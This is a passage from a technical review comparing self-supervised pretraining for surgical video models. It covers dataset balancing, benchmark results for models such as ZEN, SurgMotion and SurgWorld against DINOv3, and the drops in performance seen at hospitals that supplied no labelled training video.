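*SurgBench* (2025) reports similar transfer. Pretraining on its broad surgical collection raised performance by 2.69 per cent on LapGyn4, a set of gynaecological operations that differ from most of the pretraining video. Pretraining on a mix of two datasets, one of robotic training exercises and one of gallbladder removal, also improved results on each. But the comparison was with models trained from scratch, so the benefit could come from pretraining itself rather than the mixture.

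### Balancing a very large collection

By March 2026, the largest collections were far bigger. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Pretraining for Surgical Foundation Models*, assembled 10,535 videos with 214.5 million frames, four fifths of them from the web. Laparoscopy and endoscopy of the digestive tract dominate this collection. To keep them from dominating the pretraining as well, the group used balanced sampling:

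1. A general image network, DINOv3, turns each of about 554,000 clips into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A clustering program sorts the clips into 25,000 groups of similar ones, merges those into 5,000 larger groups and merges these again into 1,000.
3. The program spreads its choices across the groups and keeps about a tenth of the clips, favouring those nearest the centre of each group.

To pretrain their SurgRec models, Lu and colleagues then mixed these clips with 2,790 videos from public datasets. They trained one version by masked reconstruction and another by prediction in latent space. They also trained a masked-reconstruction network on the raw collection with the same amount of computing.

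Two of their published tables are inconsistent. One gives accuracy on each of 16 datasets, and the other summarizes those scores as averages within four kinds of surgery. Only the summary row for the unbalanced network matches the averages of the individual scores.

| Kind of surgery | Unbalanced | Balanced, as in the summary table | Balanced, recalculated from the 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
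| Cataract | 17.9 | 22.2 | 23.2 |
| Robotic | 22.8 | 47.4 | 42.5 |
| Endoscopy | 56.7 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| Laparoscopy | 35.5 | 33.1 | 39.6 |

The mismatch between the summary table and the individual scores changes whether balancing appears to help or hurt on laparoscopy. According to the summary table, balancing lowered the laparoscopy score by 2.4 points, as one might expect when laparoscopic clips make up less of the pretraining. The individual scores show a gain of 4.1 points. The discrepancy is larger for the baseline, ordinary VideoMAE. Lu and colleagues give SurgRec's average advantage over it as 3.18 points, but averaging the 16 individual scores gives 17.0.

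The accuracies are also very low. SurgRec's two versions score 29.3 and 31.1 per cent on Cholec80, compared with 91.5 per cent for SurgVISTA, but the tests are too different for a fair comparison. Every Cholec80 score in the SurgRec table is a whole number of correct answers out of 273, which is consistent with a test of roughly one clip for each phase of 40 videos. SurgVISTA's test has 88,494 frames from 35 videos, so long phases count for more. Always naming the longest phase would score about 40 per cent on the frames but about 15 per cent on the clips. VideoMAE scored 14.65 per cent on the clips, or 40 out of 273, which is the same score as always naming a phase that has one clip in each video.

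Other scores show the same pattern. All seven networks in the table score 15.69 on one cataract dataset, and six of the seven score 53.33 on a colonoscopy dataset that may have as few as 15 test clips. Many of these networks had probably learned little more than to give the most common answer. A ranking based on such scores may not hold after proper fine-tuning.

Balancing probably does help. In the individual scores, the balanced network beats the unbalanced one on 14 of the 16 datasets and ties on the other two. Both tables show gains on cataract, robotic and endoscopic video. The sizes of the gains are much less certain, and the effect on laparoscopy is still unclear.

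Balancing may not be the only cause of the gain. The balanced run drew 40.5 per cent of its material from the public datasets, which supply about 19 per cent of the frames in the raw collection. If the unbalanced run sampled the raw collection in proportion, the balanced run had about twice as much video from the sources used in the tests. Lu and colleagues list 15 of their 16 test datasets among the pretraining sources and don't mention removing the test videos. They kept each dataset's training and test videos separate for fine-tuning, but that would not keep the test videos out of pretraining.

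Lu and colleagues attribute SurgRec's results to scale as well as balance, but none of their experiments varies the amount of video. The balanced network was trained on only a tenth of the clips in the sampled pool. If anything, their result suggests that a smaller, better-chosen collection can work better than a larger one.

### Relevance and variety

Together, these studies suggest that relevance matters most when pretraining video is scarce and that variety helps once there is plenty. Jaspers and colleagues found both effects with a single method. At around 250,000 frames, pretraining on video of the matching procedure worked better for two of the three operations, and at 2.6 million frames the mixture worked better for all three. SurgVISTA's gallbladder scores rose quickly as gallbladder video was added to the collection and then levelled off, but its scores on other operations kept rising.

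In the work on surgical skill by Anastasiou and colleagues, pretraining on a few hours of closely related video worked about as well as pretraining on about 200 hours of other material, which fits the first half of this pattern. They also tried EndoViT, which other researchers had pretrained on 700,000 images from nine endoscopic datasets. It did worse than their own networks throughout, and sometimes worse than random weights. They suggest that too much variety may weaken what a network learns about fine movements. However, EndoViT learned from still images and their own networks learned from clips, a difference that could matter just as much for judging how a surgeon moves.

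A simple explanation is that video of one procedure has limited variety. Early on, each relevant video adds new examples of the tissue and instruments in the test. With enough repetition, the network starts to learn details peculiar to those recordings, which would explain why scores fall after 25 passes. Video of other operations then adds new examples of bleeding, smoke, glare and moving tools, even if the anatomy is different.

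This explanation does not account for one result from Alapatt and colleagues, where adding 375 videos of other procedures to 45 gallbladder videos made the initialisation worse in some settings. There are two possible reasons, but nobody has tested either. First, their larger sets may have had fewer passes, in which case the network saw each gallbladder video less often. Jaspers and colleagues kept the number of passes the same, so adding other procedures did not reduce how often the network saw the relevant frames. Second, the training objective could matter, because a mixture of procedures makes frames easier to tell apart, which could weaken what a network learns from MoCo v2 but not from DINO.

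The point at which variety starts to matter more than relevance is also unknown. The oesophagus set had only 28 relevant videos, fewer than the 45 in the Alapatt experiment, yet adding other procedures did no harm and helped very little. That point probably depends on the task, the network, the training time and the number of videos. The evidence suggests that the safer way to assemble a collection is to keep all the video of the target procedure, add other operations if there is enough computing power to train for longer, and keep the most common procedures from dominating.

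This account leaves out the number of hospitals because no study varies it alone. The bypass videos added to SurgVISTA's pretraining data brought in a hospital in Bern, but also 140 operations of a new kind. EndoSSL's data went from one hospital to eight, but the number of frames also grew more than a hundredfold. SurgVISTA's developers call for experiments that vary the mix of procedures while keeping the size of the collection fixed, and the number of hospitals needs to be tested in the same way.

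An archive like the one behind EndoSSL would be large enough to test whether pretraining on video from several hospitals transfers better than pretraining on the same amount from one. If its roughly 2,750 gallbladder removals are spread fairly evenly, each of the eight centres has more than 300. A researcher could pretrain one network on 200 operations from a single centre and another on 25 from each of the eight, with the same number of frames and training steps. Repeating the single-centre run for every centre would make the result less dependent on one unusual hospital. The researcher would then fine-tune all the networks on the same labels and test them on video from the hospital that supplied the labels and from an outside hospital. If the eight-centre network's performance dropped less at the outside hospital and was no worse at the hospital that supplied the labels, that would be a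 reason to pool video across hospitals even when one of them already has plenty.

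## Benchmarks of surgical and general-purpose pretrained models

Most hospitals that want a surgical model will download pretrained weights instead of pretraining their own. Besides surgical and ImageNet weights, they can now choose DINOv3, which was pretrained on about 1.7 billion general images, or VideoMAEv2, which was pretrained by masked reconstruction on thousands of hours of general video. Surgical pretraining could perform worse than these two models even if it has beaten ImageNet pretraining in every experiment so far.

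In the 2026 benchmarks, DINOv3 usually beats the older surgical models. The newest surgical models beat DINOv3, but almost all the evidence for this comes from the groups that built them.

### Early surgical models and ZEN

Three early models, Endo-FM (2023), EndoViT (2024) and GSViT (2024), now serve mainly as baselines. Endo-FM learned to match different views of the same clip, using about 33,000 short endoscopy clips. GSViT was trained on by far the most data, about 70 million frames, but it usually ranks last or close to last.

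In February 2026, Park and colleagues compared these models with ZEN, which they pretrained on 4.3 million frames. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, including phase recognition, estimating depth and answering questions about images. On the 15 tasks that use labelled training data, ZEN averaged 0.579 with a frozen encoder, and the runner-up, SurgeNet, averaged 0.536. After fine-tuning, the averages were 0.603 and 0.550, so ZEN scored higher with a frozen encoder than any other model did after fine-tuning.

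These averages mix F1, Dice, depth errors and measures of how closely a written answer matches a reference, so a lead of 0.04 has no clear practical meaning. The ranks are easier to interpret. ZEN came first on all 15 tasks with a frozen encoder and on nearly all after fine-tuning.

Some of ZEN's first places are effectively ties. On the critical view of safety task in Cholec80-CVS, fine-tuned ZEN had a mAP of 0.386 and PeskaVLP had 0.382 (P = 0.66). With frozen encoders, the scores were 0.382 and 0.369 (P = 0.52). ZEN therefore did about as well on this task as PeskaVLP, one of the two networks it was trained to imitate. PeskaVLP was trained on about 26,000 surgical clips paired with narration.

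The only general-purpose model in the comparison is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with labels. ZEN's results say nothing about DINOv3.

### Pituitary surgery

Park and colleagues call six of their test datasets external because ZEN's pretraining did not include them. Most of these datasets still show types of operations that ZEN saw in pretraining, which included hysterectomies, rectal resections and prostate removals from other sources, as well as operations on pigs. Pituitary surgery, in which the surgeon reaches a gland under the brain through the nose, is the only named procedure that appears to be missing. The pretraining data may include it, though, because about 900,000 of the frames come from YouTube videos that nobody sorted by procedure.

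For the pituitary test, the group connected each encoder to a small language model and trained it to answer fixed-choice questions, such as which instrument is in view. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ZEN | 55.1 | 60.4 |
| SurgeNet | 47.1 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet | 47.7 | 55.2 |
| Endo-FM | 47.6 | 52.1 |
| PeskaVLP | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| EndoViT | 41.6 | 50.8 |
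| GSViT | 25.7 | 24.9 |

With frozen encoders, ImageNet weights did slightly better than every earlier surgical model. ZEN was 7 points ahead of them, so pretraining on abdominal surgery can help with an operation elsewhere in the body. But after fine-tuning, ZEN's lead over SurgeNet was not significant.

Pretraining on surgical video was not by itself enough to beat ImageNet pretraining. Park and colleagues pretrained a masked autoencoder and SimDINOv2 on the same surgical frames. When frozen, the masked autoencoder scored 42.9, below the ImageNet model, while SimDINOv2 scored 54.5. As in SurgVISTA's cataract tests, all the models learned from labelled video of the new operation.

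### SurgMotion and SurgWorld against DINOv3

SurgMotion, also called UniSurg, is the latent-prediction model that Wu and colleagues first posted in February 2026. They pretrained it on 3,658 hours of video from 50 sources and compared it with DINOv3, VideoMAE and about ten surgical and endoscopic models, all with frozen encoders. SurgMotion had the highest F1 on all eight phase recognition datasets. It scored 84.2 on Cholec80, compared with 81.2 for DINOv3, and 51.2 on a varied set of eye operations, where DINOv3 scored 40.0.

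SurgMotion's lead was wider still on pituitary surgery, where it scored 75.5 against 55.8 for DINOv3 and 56.9 for VideoMAE. But this is the opposite of ZEN's test, because more than three quarters of SurgMotion's pretraining hours are neurosurgery, including the pituitary test dataset itself. The other seven datasets also show types of surgery covered in pretraining, so none of the eight includes a procedure that was new to the model.

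GastroNet, a baseline in the same table, was pretrained on five million images of the digestive tract and scored 65.2 on pituitary surgery, more than 9 points above DINOv3. Endoscopic images may have similar enough lighting and optics for this pretraining to transfer, although GastroNet only equalled DINOv3 on Cholec80.

*SurgWorld*, from November 2026, used less than a tenth as much video, 348 hours, all of it public. The model takes part of a clip and predicts the features of another clip from the same operation, given how far apart the two are in time and position. A second loss makes it copy DINOv3's sense of which parts of a frame look alike:

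L = Σ ‖S(SurgWorld) − S(DINOv3)‖², summed over the time steps of a clip

Each entry of S is the cosine similarity between the features of two patches. SurgWorld therefore learns from surgical video and a general-purpose model at the same time.

Its developers tested every model with a frozen encoder. The table gives F1 scores for phase recognition, using the better of two model sizes for DINOv3 and VideoMAEv2. The "earlier surgical" column shows the best earlier model trained on surgical or endoscopic images without text. "V-JEPA 2, retrained" is a plain V-JEPA 2 network that the developers pretrained on SurgWorld's own video.

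| Dataset | In SurgWorld's pretraining | VideoMAEv2 | DINOv3 | Earlier surgical | V-JEPA 2, retrained | SurgWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | Yes | 72.8 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| M2CAI16 | Yes | 62.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 72.5 | 77.1 |
| AutoLaparo | Yes | 58.7 | 67.6 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 72.6 |
| Cataract-101 | Yes | 79.4 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 91.0 |
| CATARACTS | No | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 78.2 |
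| Cataract-21 | No | 73.7 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| PmLR50 (liver) | No | 56.6 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 67.7 |

DINOv3 outperformed the earlier surgical models on six of the seven datasets and nearly tied with them on the liver dataset. VideoMAEv2 outperformed them on only three. A hospital choosing a pretrained model in 2025 would probably have done better with DINOv3 than with most surgical models.

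The liver results are the best evidence on unfamiliar procedures, because SurgWorld's pretraining data has no liver resections. SurgWorld scored 11 points higher than VideoMAEv2 on them. Yet the retrained V-JEPA 2, which was trained on the same surgical video, scored about the same as the general-purpose models. Predicting clips at other times and positions raised the score to 61.2, and using DINOv3 as a teacher added the last 6.5 points. Using VideoMAE as the teacher instead hardly changed the liver score. SurgWorld's advantage therefore came from a better method and a general-purpose teacher as well as from surgical video.

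The liver score is also sensitive to the weight of the copying loss, falling from 67.7 to 59.5 when that weight was cut to a tenth of its value. The developers chose the weight based on results across these same benchmarks, while DINOv3 had no such tuning.

SurgWorld has a small lead in assessing the critical view of safety, with 59.4 per cent accuracy on Endoscapes compared with 58.2 per cent for DINOv3. GSViT and another model both had an accuracy of 57.3 per cent and an F1 of 18.2, the same scores a model gets by always giving the most common of the four answers.

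### Adding surgical video to DINOv3

Finished models differ in pretraining video, objective and network size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these factors. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* holds more of them fixed. It freezes each encoder and trains the same network on top to recognise 19 phases in 115 labelled cataract operations, using five-fold cross-validation.

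| Encoder | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.7 | 67.7 |
| I3D, labelled everyday video | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| V-JEPA 2, large | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| DINOv3, base | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| DINOv3, large | 82.2 | 75.8 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 83.4 | 76.5 |

DINOv3's advantage over V-JEPA 2 may be surprising, since DINOv3 processes single images and V-JEPA 2 processes video. The comparison was not entirely even, because the group computed V-JEPA 2's features only at every fourth frame and interpolated the rest, which may have blurred short phases.

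None of these encoders had initially been trained on surgical video. After continued pretraining on 1,000 unlabelled videos of phacoemulsification, a related cataract operation that breaks up the lens with ultrasound, the large DINOv3's F1 fell from 75.8 to 72.6 and the base version's from 71.2 to 70.5. Further training on 157 labelled cataract operations raised the base version to 74.1, but the large one reached only 74.0, below its original 75.8. V-JEPA 2's accuracy dropped by more than 6 points after both training stages.

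Pretraining on SurgeNet, a much broader collection than the cataract study's, gave a better result. *Towards Effective Surgical Representation Learning with DINO Models* (De Jong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied DINO objectives on surgical data, and the segmentation model in *ATLAS* starts from weights trained with DINOv3's objective on SurgeNet's frames. Without this surgical pretraining, the model's Dice fell from 0.70 to 0.67. Pretraining may have helped here and hurt in the cataract study because SurgeNet covers many procedures rather than one, but this is only a guess, since the tasks and training recipes also differed.

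*ATLAS* also compares existing models on 20 test videos, which cover nine of its 14 procedures. SurgeNet's three versions had Dice scores of 0.60 or 0.61, EndoViT had 0.57, DINOv3 had 0.56 and Endo-FM had 0.37. However, DINOv3 had only a single linear layer to turn its features into outlines, while SurgeNet had a more capable decoder. SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model, matched SurgeNet with a score of 0.60 when it had a proper decoder. SurgeNet has about a fifteenth as many weights, which would matter in an operating room with limited hardware.

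### The same models in two papers

New models tend to come first in the papers that introduce them. This is true of ZEN, SurgMotion, SurgWorld, the ATLAS model and the model in *Surg-3M* (2025), which came first on Cholec80 and three other datasets. Some of this is selection, since a new model that lost to existing ones would be less likely to be written up, but the baselines are also a problem.

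Wu et al. and the SurgWorld paper both trained the same kind of four-block, attention-based head on frozen encoders, but they reported very different F1 scores on Cholec80.

| Model | In the SurgMotion paper | In the SurgWorld paper |
|---|---|---|
| SurgMotion | 84.2 | 73.4 |
| DINOv3, large | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| SurgeNet | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| EndoViT | 36.8 | 73.5 |
| Endo-FM | 36.1 | 76.5 |

Endo-FM's score rose 40 points from one paper to the other, while SurgMotion fell from first place to well behind DINOv3. On the liver dataset, SurgMotion's F1 was 85.7 in one paper and 55.1 in the other. Neither paper explains these differences, which are larger than most of the leads the papers report. They could come from the settings of the added head, the way each group fed video into the encoders, or a mismatch between the released weights and the ones Wu and colleagues tested.

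Some baselines in the SurgMotion paper seem not to have learned their task. On a dataset of open surgery, six models have the same accuracy (48.34) and the same F1 (8.15), as if each predicted the same class for every input. Another model's results in that table are identical to its results in a different table. Outperforming these baselines is weak evidence that a new pretraining method is better.

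Both papers include one test where the labels and the test images come from different collections. They trained models to outline polyps (growths in the bowel) on two colonoscopy datasets, then tested them on those two and on three others. Averaging the published Dice scores gives the drop from familiar to unfamiliar datasets, in points:

| Model | Drop in the SurgMotion paper | Drop in the SurgWorld paper |
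|---|---|---|
| SurgMotion | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| DINOv3 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| SurgWorld | Not tested | 12.9 |

The SurgMotion figure for DINOv3 is for the larger of its two versions. One paper reports that SurgMotion loses less performance than DINOv3 on new data, while the other reports that it loses much more. SurgWorld scores slightly higher than DINOv3 on all five polyp datasets but has a slightly larger drop, so here the gain from pretraining did not come with a smaller loss on unfamiliar data. Colonoscopy also differs greatly from laparoscopy, and three small image collections are not enough to settle the question.

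### Following Cholec80 through pretraining and testing

Surgical models have often seen part of a benchmark before the test begins. Cholec80 and ZEN make a good example because Park and colleagues were careful and described what they did:

1. They put 40 of the 80 videos into the pretraining collection, without labels.
2. For phase recognition, they set aside 32 other videos for testing. In each of five runs, they drew 40 training videos and 8 validation videos from the remaining 48, which include all 40 from pretraining.
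3. They split Cholec80-CVS, which uses the same recordings, in the same way.
4. For CholecT50, they trained and validated on the 40 videos that ZEN had already seen and tested on 10 that it had not.
5. For CholecSeg8k, they tested on four operations that were not in the pretraining collection and used the other 13 for training and validation.

No test videos leaked into ZEN's pretraining, but unlike the ImageNet model, ZEN had already been trained on most of the training videos. Its pretraining collection also includes all 201 Endoscapes operations, which are also from Strasbourg. By the time ZEN is tested on the 32 test videos, it has been trained on 241 recordings of gallbladder removal from the same city.

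These scores, like SurgeNet's results on the oesophagus, are more relevant to a hospital that pretrains on its own archive than to one that downloads the weights.

SurgWorld's developers also kept test videos out of pretraining, using 40 Cholec80 videos for pretraining and 35 for evaluation. The five unused videos are probably the five that also appear in M2CAI16, another pretraining source. For SurgMotion, Wu and colleagues list 121 gallbladder videos from Cholec80 and M2CAI16. The two datasets contain 80 and 41 videos, so pretraining appears to have included all of them, and the paper doesn't mention holding out the test sets.

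Overlap between pretraining and evaluation data is unlikely to be the main reason SurgWorld performs better. If it were, SurgWorld's largest leads should be on the datasets in its pretraining data, but it led DINOv3 by 4 to 8 points on those four and by 8 to 15 on the other three. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in difficulty and Cataract-21 has only three videos for validation and testing.

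### Few hospitals and edited video

ZEN's benchmark has 20 tasks, but its range is limited because half of them come from two sources that also supplied pretraining video. Five use gallbladder video from the Cholec80 family, and five use liver operations from the group's own hospital in Seoul.

In all of these comparisons except the polyp test, the labelled training video and the test video come from the same dataset, even when the encoder wasn't pretrained on that dataset. The rankings therefore don't measure how much performance drops on external data.

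Web video makes the pretraining collections more varied, but people who upload operations tend to choose clear ones and cut the dull or messy parts. ZEN's collection is consistent with this. YouTube supplies 48 per cent of its frames, and the average YouTube video contributes about ten and a half minutes, compared with 35 minutes for the Cholec80 videos and 85 for the liver operations from Seoul. Different procedures could explain some of the gap, but many of the YouTube videos must be excerpts.

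The missing minutes probably include long stretches of slow dissection, bleeding that takes time to control, and a dirty lens. Park and colleagues also removed frames in which the surgical field was not visible, which is sensible for pretraining, but a model in an operating room receives those frames too. *ATLAS* also takes its labelled clips from web video, and most last less than 30 seconds. It was designed to include as many different scenes as possible, so it is a good test of anatomy across procedures but doesn't show well how a model performs over a two-hour operation.

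## Tests at hospitals absent from the labelled training data

Researchers can use the gastric bypass videos from Strasbourg and Bern to measure the external drop, the fall in a model's score at a hospital that supplied none of its labels. The drop between these two hospitals is large. No study has cleanly measured whether surgical pretraining reduces the external drop.

### Strasbourg and Bern

Lavanchy and colleagues trained and tested a model on MultiBypass140 in seven combinations, with 40 training and 20 test videos per hospital. Their model starts from ImageNet weights. A ResNet-50 extracts features from single frames, and a second network processes the features over time and predicts phases and steps together. The table gives F1 scores.

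| Labelled training video | Test hospital | Phases | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Strasbourg | 79.9 | 57.3 |
| Strasbourg | Bern | 39.1 | 23.2 |
| Bern | Bern | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Bern | Strasbourg | 33.1 | 23.8 |
| Both | Strasbourg | 81.9 | 58.4 |
| Both | Bern | 60.6 | 46.8 |
| Both | Both | 71.3 | 52.6 |

On phase recognition, the Strasbourg model transfers better than the Bern model when each is compared with a model trained on the test hospital's own labels. The Strasbourg model scores 23.4 points below the local model in Bern, while the Bern model scores 46.8 points below the local model in Strasbourg. Comparing each model with its score at its own hospital reverses the ranking, with the Strasbourg model losing 40.8 points in Bern and the Bern model losing 29.3 in Strasbourg. Bern's videos are harder even for a model trained there, which inflates the Strasbourg model's drop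 and shrinks the Bern model's.

Averaging the two drops gets around this problem. Suppose a score is the sum of three parts: the quality q of the training set, the ease e of the test videos, and a bonus m when both come from the same hospital. For hospitals A and B, q cancels and the drops are:

drop(A → B) = e(A) − e(B) + m

drop(B → A) = e(B) − e(A) + m

The average of the two drops is m, whichever hospital has the harder videos. Real scores don't add up exactly like this, but the average is fairer than either drop alone. It is 35.1 points for phases and 29.1 for steps.

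Phase accuracy falls less than F1, by 17.9 points for the Strasbourg model and 20.9 for the Bern model. F1 weights short and long phases equally, so the difference suggests that performance drops most on the short ones.

Training on both hospitals removes nearly all of the loss. Compared with a model trained only on local labels, the joint model is 2.1 points better on phases in Strasbourg and 1.8 points worse in Bern. The paper's abstract describes joint training as better than single-hospital training, but by F1 this holds only in Strasbourg. Because both hospitals supplied labels, these results don't test the joint model at an outside hospital, but they do show that one network can learn both ways of operating.

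The joint model's overall score of 71.3 is the average of 81.9 at one hospital and 60.6 at the other, so it doesn't show the 21-point gap between them. Park and colleagues compare surgical and ImageNet initialisations on MultiBypass140 using a single score for each, so their results don't show whether the gain came from one hospital or both.

### Differences in the order of steps

In Strasbourg, a phase tends to occur in most videos or in none. Most Bern videos contain only some of the phases, because surgeons there don't routinely divide the omentum or close the two tissue gaps. These steps account for three of the 12 phases, so a model trained in Bern gets few examples of them. This shortage can't explain the whole loss. The Bern model had an F1 of 33.1 on Strasbourg videos, which have ten phases on average, while a model that missed these three phases but recognised the rest perfectly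 would score about 70.

Lavanchy and colleagues suggest two causes, the look of the video and the order of events. Their results for the ResNet-50 alone help separate these causes because it has no information about order.

| Labels → test | Single frames, phase F1 | With the network that follows order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg → Strasbourg | 71.1 | 79.9 | 8.7 |
| Strasbourg → Bern | 29.5 | 39.1 | 9.5 |
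| Bern → Bern | 42.4 | 62.4 | 20.0 |
| Bern → Strasbourg | 32.7 | 33.1 | 0.4 |

The average drop is already 25.6 points with single frames, so much of the loss must come from appearance or from how often each phase occurs. The second network adds about as much to the Strasbourg model in Bern as in Strasbourg. It adds 20 points to the Bern model in Bern, but almost nothing in Strasbourg. What a model learns about order in Strasbourg seems useful in Bern, but not the other way round.

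*Recognizing Surgical Phases Anywhere* (2025) found the same asymmetry with a different method. It summarises a hospital's workflow as a graph of which phase follows which, then uses the graph to refine a model's predictions. With few labelled examples, a hospital's own graph improved performance by 17.0 per cent in Strasbourg and 13.7 per cent in Bern. Strasbourg's graph also helped in Bern, but Bern's graph worsened results in Strasbourg. This is probably because a Bern operation resembles a Strasbourg operation with some parts left out, so Bern's graph would contain few paths through phases that Strasbourg surgeons almost always perform.

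Models can also use timing as a shortcut. In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the step in a MultiBypass140 clip without showing them the video. The clip's position in the recording was enough to get 37 per cent of the questions right, compared with 7 per cent for always naming the most common step. A model that learned this timing from Bern videos would apply it to videos from Strasbourg, where operations take longer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore removed the recording time from their questions before testing a Bern-trained model on Strasbourg video.

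### Cameras, instruments and operations

Moving from one hospital to another changes many things at once. An older experiment by Kitaguchi, Fujino and colleagues (2022), in *Limited generalizability of single deep neural network for surgical instrument segmentation*, changed them one at a time. They trained a network to outline three instruments in 4,074 images from 85 bowel operations, all recorded with the same make of camera. The network started from weights trained on everyday images. They then tested it on four sets of video:

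| Test video | Videos | Average precision | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 10 | 0.941 | 0.887 |
| Different recording systems | 5 | 0.866 | 0.671 |
| Different forceps | 3 | 0.772 | 0.676 |
| Different operations | 16 | 0.588 | 0.395 |

Average precision falls slightly with a new recording system, more with new forceps, and most with a new operation. Overlap, however, falls about as much with a new recording system (0.216) as with new forceps (0.211). For a robot that has to follow the edge of an instrument, the recording system could therefore matter as much as the forceps.

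The two measures diverge most on video from a Stryker camera, with an average precision of 0.893 and an overlap of 0.608. Average precision here counts an instrument as found only if its outline overlaps the expert's by more than 0.75. If the network found at least 89 per cent of the instruments this well, the mean overlap across real instruments should be at least 0.67, above the reported 0.608. False detections probably also lower the overlap score, in which case the new camera may have led the network to mark instruments that weren't there.

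Accuracy fell more on some new operations than on others. Average precision was 0.782 on stomach surgery, 0.513 on liver surgery and 0.468 on gallbladder removal, although the instruments were the same. Kitaguchi and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls further as the background looks less like the training images. Alapatt and colleagues also found that changing the procedure mattered more than changing the hospital, but they varied the pretraining video, while Kitaguchi and colleagues varied the test video.

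The forceps result is the least certain. It comes from three videos and partly depends on a naming choice, because the network had to classify a needle holder as forceps. Kitaguchi and colleagues left out blurred and misty images, so the losses in ordinary video could be larger. They used video from five institutions but grouped the test sets by equipment and operation, so the results don't show the drop at any particular hospital.

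*CPKD* (2025) tested phase recognition in endoscopic submucosal dissection, which removes early tumours from the lining of the digestive tract. Its model did worse on 95 videos from two outside centres than on the internal test set. The paper attributes this to differences in tools and operators' experience, but doesn't vary either one separately. *RobustSurg* (2025) trained segmentation models on the CaDIS cataract images and tested them on a second cataract collection, Cataract-1K. It reports Cataract-1K results for only two classes, so the test covers only a small part of what changes between the collections.

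### Even accuracy at hospitals that supplied labels

An earlier and much larger study seems to contradict these losses. In *Impact of data on generalization of AI for surgical intelligence applications* (2020), Bar, Neimark and colleagues, most of whom worked for the surgical video company Theator, trained a phase recognition model on 745 gallbladder operations. The model identified the phase correctly for 91.7 per cent of the seconds in 311 test videos, and its accuracy was fairly even across the four medical centres with enough videos to compare.

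But all four centres also supplied labelled training videos. The result is therefore comparable to that of the joint model in the Strasbourg and Bern study, which also did about as well at each hospital as a model trained on that hospital's videos. The centre with the lowest accuracy had only 23 videos in the training set.

Bar and colleagues also tested a model at a hospital that supplied no labels, and the result agrees with those of the other studies. They excluded the largest centre, which had provided 1,002 of their 1,243 videos, and trained a new model on 95 videos from the other centres. Its accuracy was 89.6 per cent at the centres that supplied labels and 79.2 per cent at the excluded centre, a drop of 10.4 points.

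The paper attributes the drop in accuracy at the removed centre to the small training set. More varied training video might well have helped, but size alone can't explain the drop, because the same 95 videos were enough for nearly 90 per cent accuracy at the other centres. The removed centre's videos don't seem much harder either, since the model reached 90 per cent on them after further training on 200 labelled videos from that centre.

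The drop in accuracy for gallbladder removal is a little over half of what Lavanchy and colleagues found for gastric bypass, perhaps because gallbladder removal follows a more regular order. The model also receives the fraction of the video that has elapsed at each second, a timing cue much like the one Gao and colleagues removed. This cue should transfer well between hospitals where the operation takes a similar course. Calculating it requires the total length of the recording, so the model can only analyse an operation after it has finished.

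### Surg-R1 at five institutions

By 2026, some groups were testing much larger models on video from several hospitals. In *Surg-R1*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a vision-language model that takes an image and a question and writes out its reasoning and answer. They trained a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 2.8 million frames from 23 public datasets. They then used about 320,000 examples of written reasoning, as well as reinforcement learning, to improve its answers.

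Surg-R1 was tested on 6,145 frames from six private datasets from five institutions. Four of these datasets have a public counterpart for the same task. One of the tasks is to identify triplets of an instrument, its action and the tissue it acts on.

| Task and measure | Public dataset | Private dataset | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder phases, accuracy | Cholec80, 80.9 | Renji Hospital, Shanghai, 57.7 | 23.2 |
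| Gallbladder phases, accuracy | Cholec80, 80.9 | University Hospital of Strasbourg, 79.8 | 1.1 |
| Gallbladder triplets, mAP | CholecT50, 16.2 | Renji Hospital, 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Actions in robotic prostate removal, accuracy | SAR-RARP50, 48.1 | Chinese University of Hong Kong, 32.9 | 15.2 |

The Cholec80 training videos come from Strasbourg, which makes it a useful comparison for outside hospitals. The model's accuracy fell by about 1 point on new video from Strasbourg and by 23 points on video from an outside hospital. The datasets may differ in other ways, such as how often each phase appears.

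Jiang and colleagues report an average of 60.0 on the private datasets and 57.7 on the public ones. The private average is higher because it includes two tests of the critical view of safety, on which Surg-R1's accuracy was 92.5 per cent at West China Hospital and 87.4 per cent at Nanfang Hospital. The public average includes no such test, so comparing the two averages could hide a drop in performance on the private datasets.

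These two accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well by giving the same answer every time. On the first of the three conditions at West China Hospital, four other models each scored 84.34 per cent, probably by always answering "no", and Surg-R1 scored 84.82. At Nanfang Hospital, Surg-R1 scored the same as those four models on this condition. All the Nanfang scores are consistent with a test of only 29 images, with three questions about each. If the test was that size, Surg-R1 answered 76 of the 87 questions correctly, and Llama-4-Scout, a general-purpose model, answered 71.

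Surg-R1's advantage in recognising phases at Renji is more convincing. It scored 26.3 points higher than the best alternative, Llama-4-Scout, which scored 31.4. The paper emphasises a larger lead of 36.9 points, but that is over a surgical model that scored only 20.7. Llama-4-Scout's accuracy was only 4.4 points lower at Renji than on Cholec80, a much smaller drop than Surg-R1's, but it was poor on both datasets, so a hospital would still be better off with Surg-R1.

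We can't learn much about self-supervised pretraining from these results. Jiang and colleagues call their first training stage pretraining, but it uses the datasets' labels, rewritten as questions and answers. They also don't test Surg-R1 without that stage at the outside hospitals. Its scores there could be due to the general model, the surgical labels, the reasoning examples or the reinforcement learning.

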